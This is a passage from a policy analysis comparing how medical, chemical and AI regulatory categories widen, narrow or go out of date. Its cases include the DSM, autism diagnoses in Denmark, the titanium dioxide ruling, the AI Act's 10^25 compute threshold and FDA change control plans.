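This is strong evidence against general vertical creep in the DSM, and more persuasive because Haslam helped to produce it. It doesn't measure horizontal creep, because a new diagnosis has no earlier rate to compare with. An average of 1.0 could also include a large rise in one common disorder, offset by falls in several rare ones. Researchers also probably apply the criteria more carefully than busy family doctors or people who diagnose themselves. Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, argue that the public's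 idea of mental illness has widened, so people are better at recognising it when it is present but may be worse at recognising when it is absent.

*Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, an earlier study, used a different method and reached a different answer. It examined the wording of the criteria for 81 disorders, judged whether each change would in theory let more or fewer people qualify for a diagnosis, and found a general tendency to widen. The two results are compatible if many of the looser criteria let hardly anyone new qualify. This matters for measuring creep in the AI Act, because an amendment can look sweeping on paper but reclassify very few systems.

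### Autism in Denmark

The causes of a rise are hard to separate even with excellent records. In Denmark, reported autism increased sharply just as two changes in record-keeping took effect. Until 1994, according to The Transmitter's *Rise in autism fueled mainly by diagnostic changes*, Danish doctors used an old edition of the ICD that treated autism as a form of schizophrenia. They then switched to ICD-10, which gave autism its own category and broader criteria. A year later, the national register began to include children diagnosed as outpatients.

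Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015) followed all 677,915 children born alive in Denmark from 1980 to 1991 until the end of 2011. In *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, they estimated how much of the rise in autism prevalence each change could explain.

| Change | Share of the rise it could explain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New criteria alone | 33% | 0–70% |
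| Counting outpatients alone | 42% | 14–69% |
| Both together | 60% | 33–87% |

The separate shares add up to more than 60% because they overlap. Only the new criteria count as a wider definition of autism, because counting outpatients just changed which diagnoses reached the register. The interval for the new criteria is so wide that they may explain most of the rise or none of it.

The other 40% remains unexplained. It could reflect greater awareness among parents and doctors, a real increase in autism, or both. Hansen told Science News, in *Increase in Denmark’s autism diagnoses caused by reporting changes*, that researchers still needed to look for other factors.

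### Who lowers the thresholds?

Blood pressure is a much simpler case, because the category depends on a number. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. The same data from a national survey, which had measured 9,623 adults a few years earlier, give a prevalence of 31.9% under the old threshold and 45.6% under the new one.

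The consequences grew much less than the category did. The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%, because most of the newly labelled people were advised to start with changes such as diet and exercise. But a label's consequences can grow later. *New BP guideline* (Berg, 2025) reports that the 2025 guideline kept the lower threshold and recommends drugs even for low-risk patients in the new band if three to six months of healthier living haven't brought their pressure below 130/80.

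*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined the most recent American panel decisions on 14 common conditions. Of 16 publications, ten widened a definition, one narrowed it, and five had an unclear effect. Panels widened definitions by lowering thresholds, creating categories of "pre-disease" such as pre-hypertension, and adopting tests that detect a disease earlier. None of the publications included a rigorous assessment of the harm that widening might do.

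In the 14 panels that disclosed members' financial ties, an average of 75% of members had ties to drug or device companies. The typical member with ties had them to seven companies. Three makers of blood-pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 people on the panel that created pre-hypertension.

Panel members' financial ties may have contributed to the widening, but nearly every panel had such ties, so there was almost nothing to compare them with. The panel that narrowed its definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, had ties among 15 of its 17 members, while the arthritis panel had ties among fewer than half and still widened its definition. Specialists also have a non-financial reason to widen definitions, because they see the patients who were diagnosed too late. Moynihan and colleagues chose conditions with high costs or heavily used drugs, where pressure to widen is probably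 strongest, which may be why their result differs so much from the DSM average.

### A cancer that lost its name

Narrowing is rarer in that sample, but it happens. Pathologists used to diagnose a certain kind of thyroid tumour as cancer even if a capsule enclosed it and it had not invaded anything. Many patients then had the whole thyroid removed and took radioactive iodine.

*Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues, 2016) describes 109 people with non-invasive tumours of this type who had never received radioactive iodine, 67 of whom had had only part of the thyroid removed. After 10 to 26 years, all were alive with no sign of disease. Among 101 patients with invasive tumours, 12 had an adverse outcome, including two who died of the cancer. The researchers therefore dropped "carcinoma" from the name of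 the non-invasive tumour, now called "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP.

The boundary later needed adjusting. *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)* (Wu and Hou, 2025) reports that most follow-up studies found no harm, but in two, 6% of patients who met the criteria had adverse outcomes, including cancer that had spread. Nikiforov and colleagues responded by tightening the criteria for the milder label. In 2022 the World Health Organization extended the label to very small tumours and another subtype. Wu and Hou cite an estimate that the change could spare more than 30,000 people a year a cancer diagnosis.

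The pathologists could do this because hospitals had kept the slides and the patients' records for decades. An AI provider trying to show that its kind of product belonged in a lower tier would rarely have ten years of results from one unchanged system.

### New hazard classes for chemicals

In 2023 the EU widened its chemical labelling law, CLP, by adding hazard classes for substances that disrupt hormones and for substances that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or spread through water. The substances themselves had not changed, and authorities had already identified some of them as hormone disruptors under other laws, so the new classes partly put existing knowledge on the label.

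The German chemical industry association, VCI (2023), objected that the consequences go far beyond labels. Changes to CLP carry over into REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, and into EU rules on biocides and cosmetics. VCI said the Commission's impact assessment had left out a large part of the resulting costs. Some of these laws restrict a substance because of its hazard class, without a separate assessment of whether anyone is exposed to enough of it to cause harm.

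That complaint is reasonable, but it is mainly about the other laws. If a hazard class triggers overly strict rules in cosmetics law, lawmakers can change those rules without removing the warning that workers see on the drum.

VCI had a stronger argument against a related proposal to transfer substances automatically into the new classes if the authorities had already listed them as hormone disruptors elsewhere. It pointed out that the expert committee for harmonised classifications usually discusses a substance over several meetings, while the committee behind one of the existing lists mostly needs only one. The criteria could also differ. However, reassessing each substance could take years, during which the label would omit a hazard that the authorities had already recognised. VCI also disliked the EU going ahead of the United Nations system, since companies would need different labels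 inside and outside Europe for some time.

### Do firms change with their label?

Unlike chemicals, people react to how they are classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the result a "looping effect". In Haslam's account, experts define a kind of person, and people who recognise themselves in the description begin to act differently and understand their experience differently. The experts then find that these people no longer quite fit the description, so they revise it, and the process starts again. Hacking's best-known examples are multiple personality and autism.

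Haslam suggests that looping could make widening self-reinforcing. As more people receive diagnoses, mental illness would seem more ordinary, more people would seek help, and the category would widen further. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes a similar hypothesis, in which high estimates of mental illness prompt awareness campaigns that lead more people to interpret their troubles as illness. Both hypotheses are plausible but very hard to test because they concern a whole society.

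AI firms also respond to categories, and regulators respond to the firms. In its draft rule on linked components, for example, the Commission anticipates vendors who split up a hiring tool. But vendors respond by calculating costs, whereas Hacking was describing people whose understanding of themselves changes. Another difference is that most AI vendors would rather stay out of the high-risk tier, while a diagnosis can attract people because it explains their troubles or gives them access to care.

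Firms and regulators could still widen the high-risk tier by reacting to each other. Suppose vendors of ranking tools start calling their rankings "sorted summaries", and the Commission responds by treating every summary of a job application as high-risk. The rules would then cover the vendors who were dodging them, but also a vendor that only ever offered plain summaries. No such cycle has finished under the AI Act yet.

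### The AI Act's tiers so far

In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Two years later, the appliedAI review of 106 company systems found that 18% were clearly high-risk, and that the share would be 58% if all the unclear cases were too. The higher figures aren't evidence that the category widened, because the review covered a different set of systems and much of the range from 18% to 58% comes from doubt about how to apply the draft Act. There seems to be no comparable count under the rules as amended in 2026.

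The share of systems in a tier can also be a misleading measure. In a market of 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them high-risk, 20 general assistants might account for half of all use. If those assistants moved into the high-risk tier, the tier's share of systems would rise only from 10% to 12%, but its share of use would rise by 50 percentage points.

The changes made or proposed in 2026 are easier to assess one by one.

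| Change | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people | Widens the banned tier | In force |
| General assistants count as high-risk unless the provider rules out high-risk uses | Widens the high-risk tier | Draft guidelines |
| Software that only assists, tunes performance or adds convenience is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would be dangerous | Narrows the high-risk tier | Adopted |
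| Machinery leaves the Act's direct high-risk regime | Narrows the high-risk tier | Adopted |

The rule on general assistants could affect the most people. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects national authorities to use the non-binding guidelines as a benchmark. In Haslam's terms, the rule would be vertical creep, because it would bring products that people use mostly for menus and letters into a tier designed for hiring and credit. The Commission could reply that the category hasn't widened, because it is only applying the existing definition of intended purpose to products that have changed.

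The machinery exclusion narrowed the AI Act's direct coverage. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the example of a forklift with an AI emergency brake that fails to recognise a person. Until 2026, the Act's requirements on matters such as data and cybersecurity were due to apply directly to such a brake. After lobbying by parts of the industry, lawmakers removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements to avoid duplicating the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into that regulation.

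Ståhl and Romani somewhat overstate the immediate loss when they say this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years, because the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products won't apply until August 2028 either. If the Commission meets its deadline and copies the requirements faithfully, machinery will have lost little compared with those products. The main risk is that the replacement comes late or is weaker. Ståhl and Romani are right that technical standards, which manufacturers can use in the meantime, can't create a protection that the law lacks.

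They also worry that lawmakers could narrow "safety component" further, until AI-supported braking falls outside it. The 2026 wording shouldn't have that effect, since a failed emergency brake is plainly dangerous. Software that only warns a driver is harder to classify, because it assists the user, but people may come to depend on the warning. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines clarify that only the AI Act's own definition of "safety component" counts in deciding whether a system is high-risk, even if a product law defines the term differently.

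Categories have both widened and narrowed, but in binding law the high-risk tier has so far only narrowed. It would widen under draft guidelines, which the Commission could still soften. Industry's interests may partly explain the difference from medicine. A drug company can sell more when a disease category widens, whereas a machine maker faces more paperwork when the high-risk tier widens, so lobbying on AI will mostly push for narrower categories.

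## Would tiers hold better if they attached to the system instead of its use?

Tiers attached to the system would hold better when its use changes, but other changes would still affect them. A tier based on a model's abilities stays the same when a care home starts ranking job applicants with the model, but it doesn't indicate whether the ranking is fair to them. The usual proxy for ability is the computing power used in training, which becomes outdated as developers learn to get more ability from less computing power. EU chemicals law has long classified substances by their own properties, whatever people use them for. A dispute over a white pigment, which ended in 2025, was partly about what counts as a substance's own property.

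### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, paper, pills and toys. In 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's expert committee chose the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in October 2019. The classification covered only powders in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less. Suppliers had until October 2021 to change their labels, according to *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025).

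Limiting the class to fine powders already fit poorly with the idea that a hazard belongs to the substance, because the pigment in wet paint is the same chemical but nobody inhales it as dust.

The committee relied heavily on one study of inhaled titanium dioxide, led by Heinrich. Cells in the lung normally clear dust away, but if an animal inhales enough of almost any poorly soluble dust, those cells can't keep up, the lung becomes chronically inflamed, and tumours can follow. Tumours in badly overloaded lungs are therefore poor evidence about titanium dioxide in particular, so the committee had to check how full of dust the lungs were.

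The committee calculated the dust's volume from its mass and the density of single particles. But these tiny particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense. If they were half as dense, the same mass would fill twice the calculated volume, and an overload that seemed acceptable might have been excessive.

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. In November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the classification on two grounds, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). One was that the density calculation made the committee's finding of an acceptable overload implausible.

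The other, broader ground was that a substance can be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer. The General Court took this to mean a property the substance has in and of itself. The danger here came only from particles of a certain form, size and quantity, in an overloaded lung. The committee itself had called the hazard "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

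The General Court's view has some merit. If any fine, insoluble dust has the same effect, the hazard comes from fine dust in general, and labeling only one kind is misleading. But a hazard class is supposed to ignore how much of a substance people are exposed to, and rejecting the class because the harm requires a large quantity seems to take exposure into account.

France and the Commission appealed, and in February 2025 the Court's Advocate General, Tamara Ćapeta, sided with them. In her opinion, which does not bind the judges, she argued that the law leaves the choice between competing readings of scientific data to the Commission, and that the General Court had simply disagreed with the experts' reading (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). She also wanted "intrinsic properties" interpreted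 broadly enough to include hazards arising from a substance's form, physical state or even use.

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025, but on a narrower ground than the General Court's. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains, the judges agreed that the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself which density was appropriate, because that was a scientific question. They still upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. They did not examine the argument about intrinsic properties, since the General Court had added it only for completeness.

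The experts lost because they had skipped a question, and the Court did not say what the right answer was. The distinction between finding that omission and answering the question is thin, because a judge needs some science to see that clumping is relevant at all. The campaign group foodwatch calls the judgment contradictory and fears it will encourage industry to challenge other classifications. "Contradictory" is too strong, because an appeal court can reject part of a judgment's reasoning and still keep the result, but the fear seems reasonable.

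In December 2025, the *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirmed that the classification no longer applied. This was nine years after the French proposal and six years after the Commission adopted the classification.

The judgment does not mean that the powder is safe. The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2025) says scientists still disagree about whether the tumours seen in rats could occur in people. It supports the classification as a precaution because it can't rule out lung tumours at high exposure. It also would have liked the Court to examine what "intrinsic property" means. A new proposal that corrects the density calculation could still fail because that term is undefined.

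Meanwhile, a rule about one use has survived. The EU banned titanium dioxide as a food additive in 2022, after its food safety authority could not rule out damage to DNA, and foodwatch points out that the judgment does not affect this ban.

### A line at 10^25 operations

The AI Act comes closest to hazard classification with its tier for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model belongs in the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

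The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit of 10^25. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the limit without knowing it.

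A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the notice can be due before training starts. The provider can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count in its favour, since filters don't remove a model's underlying capabilities. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the tier, but the provider has to notify again if the facts change substantially.

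The standard for exemption moves over time, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, was among the most advanced models in 2023. A new model with the same abilities would cross the threshold today and have a good case for an exemption, although it could do just as much harm as GPT-4.

The Commission can also put a model into the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model matches those already there in capabilities or impact. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. One of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act is reach, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Even this tier therefore depends partly on how many people use the model, though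 not on what they use it for.

### The one-third rule

Companies often take somebody else's model and train it further. The Commission considers them providers of a new model only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use computing power as an indicator here too, and set the threshold at a third of what the original model took to train. If the company can't know or estimate that figure, and the original model has systemic risk, it uses a third of the legal threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. For any other model, it uses a third of 10^23, the Commission's rough cutoff for calling a model general-purpose.

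| Original model | Compute used to train it | Threshold if the company knows this | Threshold if it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small general-purpose model | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Suppose a hospital group trains the Llama model further on a billion tokens of clinical notes. By the same formula, this takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, and the group would need around 5,200 times as many to become a provider. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the threshold at present, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. For the very largest models, the threshold is far lower if a company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original developer used. With Grok-3, it is 46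 times lower.

A model can also pass 10^25 operations without anybody clearly taking on the duties. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The first company stayed below 10^25, and the second added less than a third of the original compute (3 × 10^24), which is the threshold for becoming a provider. That threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider.

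A bigger weakness is that the amount of extra training is a poor indicator of its effect. Removing a model's refusals of dangerous requests takes very little computing and can change its risk a great deal, while a company could use a thousand times as much to teach it Estonian grammar with little effect on its risk.

### Three ways around a compute line

Efficiency is the simplest. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, developers could match a 2023 model that took 10^25 operations with about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the line. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, and it checked this method on models whose figures are known. From the scores of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but training had taken only 7.9 × 10^24, so the model performed like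 one above the line despite being below it. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this case could be noise, but Epoch AI also finds that newer models generally need less computing for the same scores.

Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, 2 × 10^24 to generate training text with it, and another 2 × 10^24 to train a small model on that text. The small model counts as 4 × 10^24 under the guidelines, because they exclude the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1 and o3 are above the line and the "mini" versions are probably below it, because they are small.

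The line also leaves out the computing power a model uses when answering. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they reply, which often lets them solve problems they would get wrong in a quick reply. A customer who pays for more of this gets a more capable system from the same model. Just as the pigment's danger depended on whether it was a fine powder, what a model can do depends on its condition, including its tools and the time it has. "The system itself" is therefore a less stable thing to classify than it sounds.

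### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI's list, which stops around the middle of 2025, has 33 models that Epoch estimates at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it can't rule out. The list doesn't count later versions built on the same training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

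The number rises because the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts that growth at 4.6 times a year, so the largest runs grow tenfold relative to a fixed threshold about every 18 months. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would only delay the increase. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and over 200 by 2030.

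The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, by delegated act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were about to cross the threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

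A higher threshold would put fewer ordinary models in the tier, but it would also exempt more of the small, efficient models that can already do what the largest ones did a few years ago, so no single threshold fixes both problems.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers' own safety frameworks try to measure capability more directly. In 2025 Anthropic used AI Safety Levels, OpenAI used "High" and "Critical" capability levels, and Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels". Under each framework, the company tests a model for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Stronger abilities require stronger safeguards, whatever the customer wants the model for.

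Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third safety level, whose threshold was significantly helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for its earlier models, so it applied the stricter safeguards. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The safeguards included tighter security around the model and filters for requests related to such weapons.

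Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at the second level. Epoch AI estimates, rather speculatively, that training took 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Opus 4 and 5 × 10^25 for Sonnet 4. Those figures put both models in the same tier under the EU's compute threshold, but Anthropic's tests separated them. If the tests were sound, they drew a more useful distinction than the threshold does.

Like RIVM on titanium dioxide, Anthropic favoured the stricter category because it couldn't exclude a serious harm. But Anthropic bound only itself and needed nobody's agreement, while the Commission bound every supplier of the powder and had to defend the expert committee's calculation in court.

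A company can also loosen a tier as easily as it imposes one. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework and removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including limits on using its products for political campaigning. This moved the risk from a capability tier to rules about use. The move may well be sensible, because the same skill can help a doctor persuade a patient to take medicine or help a fraudster steal the patient's money. But it also meant OpenAI no longer had to hold back a model for being too persuasive.

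### What each kind of tier misses

The three kinds of tier respond to different events. The entries for capability assume that somebody tests the model again, and tests it well.

| Event | Tier based on intended purpose | Tier based on training compute | Tier based on tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A care home starts ranking applicants with a general assistant | May change, depending on the vendor's documents | Stays the same | Stays the same |
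| A rival builds an equally able model with a tenth of the computing | Same tier for the same purpose | Rival may fall below the line | Same tier |
| A customer gives the model more tools and more time | Changes only if the purpose does | Stays the same | May rise |
| Other models become much more capable | Stays the same | Provider may be able to argue its way out | Stays the same unless the developer rewrites the threshold |

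Attaching a tier to the model has an advantage for harms that depend mostly on what the model can do. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whatever its vendor sells it for, and only one of millions of users needs to misuse it. Safeguards have to be in place before that use shows up in the logs. The vendor also can't escape the tier by renaming the product, as it could if the tier were based on purpose.

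In hiring and medicine, much more depends on the setting. The risk a dose recommendation poses to a resident depends on whether the nurse checks it and whether the assistant had information about the resident's kidneys. The fairness of a ranking depends on who applied, what the job needs and how closely the manager follows the list. The care home can't learn any of this from Anthropic's third safety level or from the number of operations used in training.

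In these fields, a simple model can be as dangerous as a more capable one. A scoring formula simple enough for a spreadsheet can reject every job applicant who took five years off to raise children. It takes almost no computing to build and would pass any test for dangerous capabilities, so only a rule about hiring would catch it.

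## Which designs keep categories current, and at what cost?

American device makers can update AI software without a new review if the regulator has already approved the plan for the update. Statisticians can revise disease codes without ruining their records if they pay to have some deaths coded under both the old and new codes. These designs work reasonably well for changes that somebody foresaw. Drift between uses is harder to fix, because a care home that starts using its AI assistant to rank applicants usually tells nobody.

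### Changes approved in advance

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A maker must apply again to change a device significantly, so a better version may go unused for months. A predetermined change control plan is meant to remove this delay. The maker submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another application.

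The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the results that count as a pass
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it. The guidance also limits gradual drift from one product to the next. Many devices get clearance because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version from before any changes under that plan.

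Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause), has had such an update. Its first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version found 37 of the 83 cases and gave 26 false alarms, while the old one found 34 and gave 29.

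The plan required the new version to meet the original targets and be less than ten percentage points worse than the old one, but not to improve on it. That margin is generous for software that originally found only 41% of cases. The share of cases found rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1, so the test rules out a large loss but doesn't establish a gain. Some of the researchers work for the maker. If the maker tests every later version on these 300 patients and keeps the ones that do well, the results will gradually come to overstate the software's performance.

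Few makers of AI medical devices use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Dabek and colleagues called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what kept makers from using the plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

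Other counts don't fit this one well. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change control plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, whose data run to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years combined, fewer than the 15 the first paper found in 2024 alone. For nine of the 34, the FDA's database conflicted with its summary of the device, and the reviewers had to resolve the difference by hand.

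Plans clearly save an application, but nobody seems to have measured whether they give patients better software. None of these studies compared the accuracy of devices with and without plans. The public summaries of the radiology devices don't describe any continuous monitoring or a level of decline that would trigger retraining. The FDA's database of adverse events wouldn't reveal much either, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, as *AEGIS* points out.

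Plans suit retraining because the maker can set the test beforehand, but a new purpose usually needs a new test. The biopsies that show whether Fibresolve's diagnosis was right would not show whether it had correctly judged who should get a lung transplant first. The FDA therefore generally requires a new application when a change affects the intended use, although *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) says that a plan can include slight adaptations of the intended use. A plan also binds only the maker, not a hospital that finds its own new use for the software. As CERRE's surgical example showed, an update that follows its plan exactly can still disrupt other systems that rely on the software's output.

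Generative systems need something broader, since their makers can't list every task in advance. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that a 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests rerunning the benchmarks after a generative device changes. This would catch an update that worsened the device's answers about drug doses, but only if the benchmarks covered them.

According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the AI Act's exemption for planned changes does not specify how detailed the plan must be, so a provider could try to use a description vague enough to cover almost anything. Regulators may converge on a stricter standard. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on what makers' plans should contain.

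### Lists of changes that count

Two engineers can read the AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" and disagree about whether the same update meets it. A list of worked examples is a low-effort way to reduce such disagreement. The EU's guidance on changes to medical devices, MDCG 2020-3, treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant. Bug fixes, security updates and new menu languages usually don't count. However, the guidance only covers whether a device with a certificate under the old rules can stay on sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that neither the guidance nor the device law behind it has a direct equivalent of "substantial modification".

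The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected products, also uses the AI Act's term "substantial modification". Under its recitals, a security patch that doesn't change the product's purpose is not a substantial modification, but adding an input field to an app can be, because attackers may exploit it. In July 2026, the European Commission announced non-binding guidance with 67 examples on several topics, including substantial modification (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The Act's main duties don't apply until 11 December 2027, so it is too early to know whether the examples make firms agree more often.

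The Siemens study found that people want examples, but the AI Office can't simply copy these two lists. A new language is a cosmetic change for most software, but if a hiring tool that has only processed German CVs starts accepting Polish ones, it will be used to assess people on whom nobody has tested it. Vendors can also use a detailed list to describe updates in ways that avoid a new assessment, since many changes can be called a "bug fix".

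### Suppliers who have to explain themselves

The EU reformed its chemical labelling law, CLP, in 2024, partly because suppliers had filed so many conflicting and outdated entries in the public inventory. Annys (2025), in *Concept and overview of CLP after the revision*, a presentation from the European Chemicals Agency, describes the new rules for the inventory:

- The agency publishes the names of the companies behind each entry, unless they successfully claim confidentiality.
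- A company that departs from the most severe classification on file has to give its reasons, and so does one that introduces a more severe one. The agency publishes both.
- A company that needs to change its classification has to update its entry within six months.
- The agency can tell companies that it considers their entry incomplete, incorrect or obsolete.

The reform entered into force in December 2024. In late 2025 the EU postponed several of its labelling rules to January 2028, including a six-month deadline for putting a more severe classification on the label. The postponement does not appear to cover the inventory rules, which were due to apply from July 2026. If so, a supplier that learns its solvent is more dangerous than it thought has a firm deadline for telling the agency, but won't have one for updating the label until 2028.

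These rules address disagreement, lag and gaming. A supplier that chose a mild label to help sales now has to defend it under its own name. But a supplier can avoid explaining anything by copying the most severe entry, even if that entry is wrong. The inventory could therefore become more uniform without becoming more accurate. Labels would also become more severe over time, which is a form of category creep.

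There are no results yet, and they will be hard to interpret because the agency has redesigned the inventory at the same time. The old display showed about 680,000 classifications. The new one shows about 380,000 from the same data, mainly because it ignores differences that concern only the label. Comparing the two totals would therefore suggest that disagreement had fallen by 44%, even if no supplier had changed a classification.

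The EU could apply the duty to give reasons to its database of AI systems. A vendor that claims the exemption for its CV summariser would then have to explain publicly why its product is exempt when a competitor registered a very similar one as high-risk.

### Reassessment when the use changes

Deployers are best placed to notice use drift. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some of them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They have to describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. Under the text that Springlex (2024) reproduces, a deployer has to update the assessment if it "considers" that any of this has changed. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

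The duty applies from 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template, a questionnaire that deployers will have to complete and send to the market surveillance authority. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks for volunteers to try the draft on one of their own systems. An online version will follow.

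The duty to update the assessment should help when a town hall buys software to assess housing applications and later extends it to benefits. It does much less for general assistants because it covers only systems that are already high-risk. An assistant that was outside that tier when the town hall bought it has no assessment to update. Most private employers are also exempt, including a retailer that uses AI to rank ten thousand job applicants, because the duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

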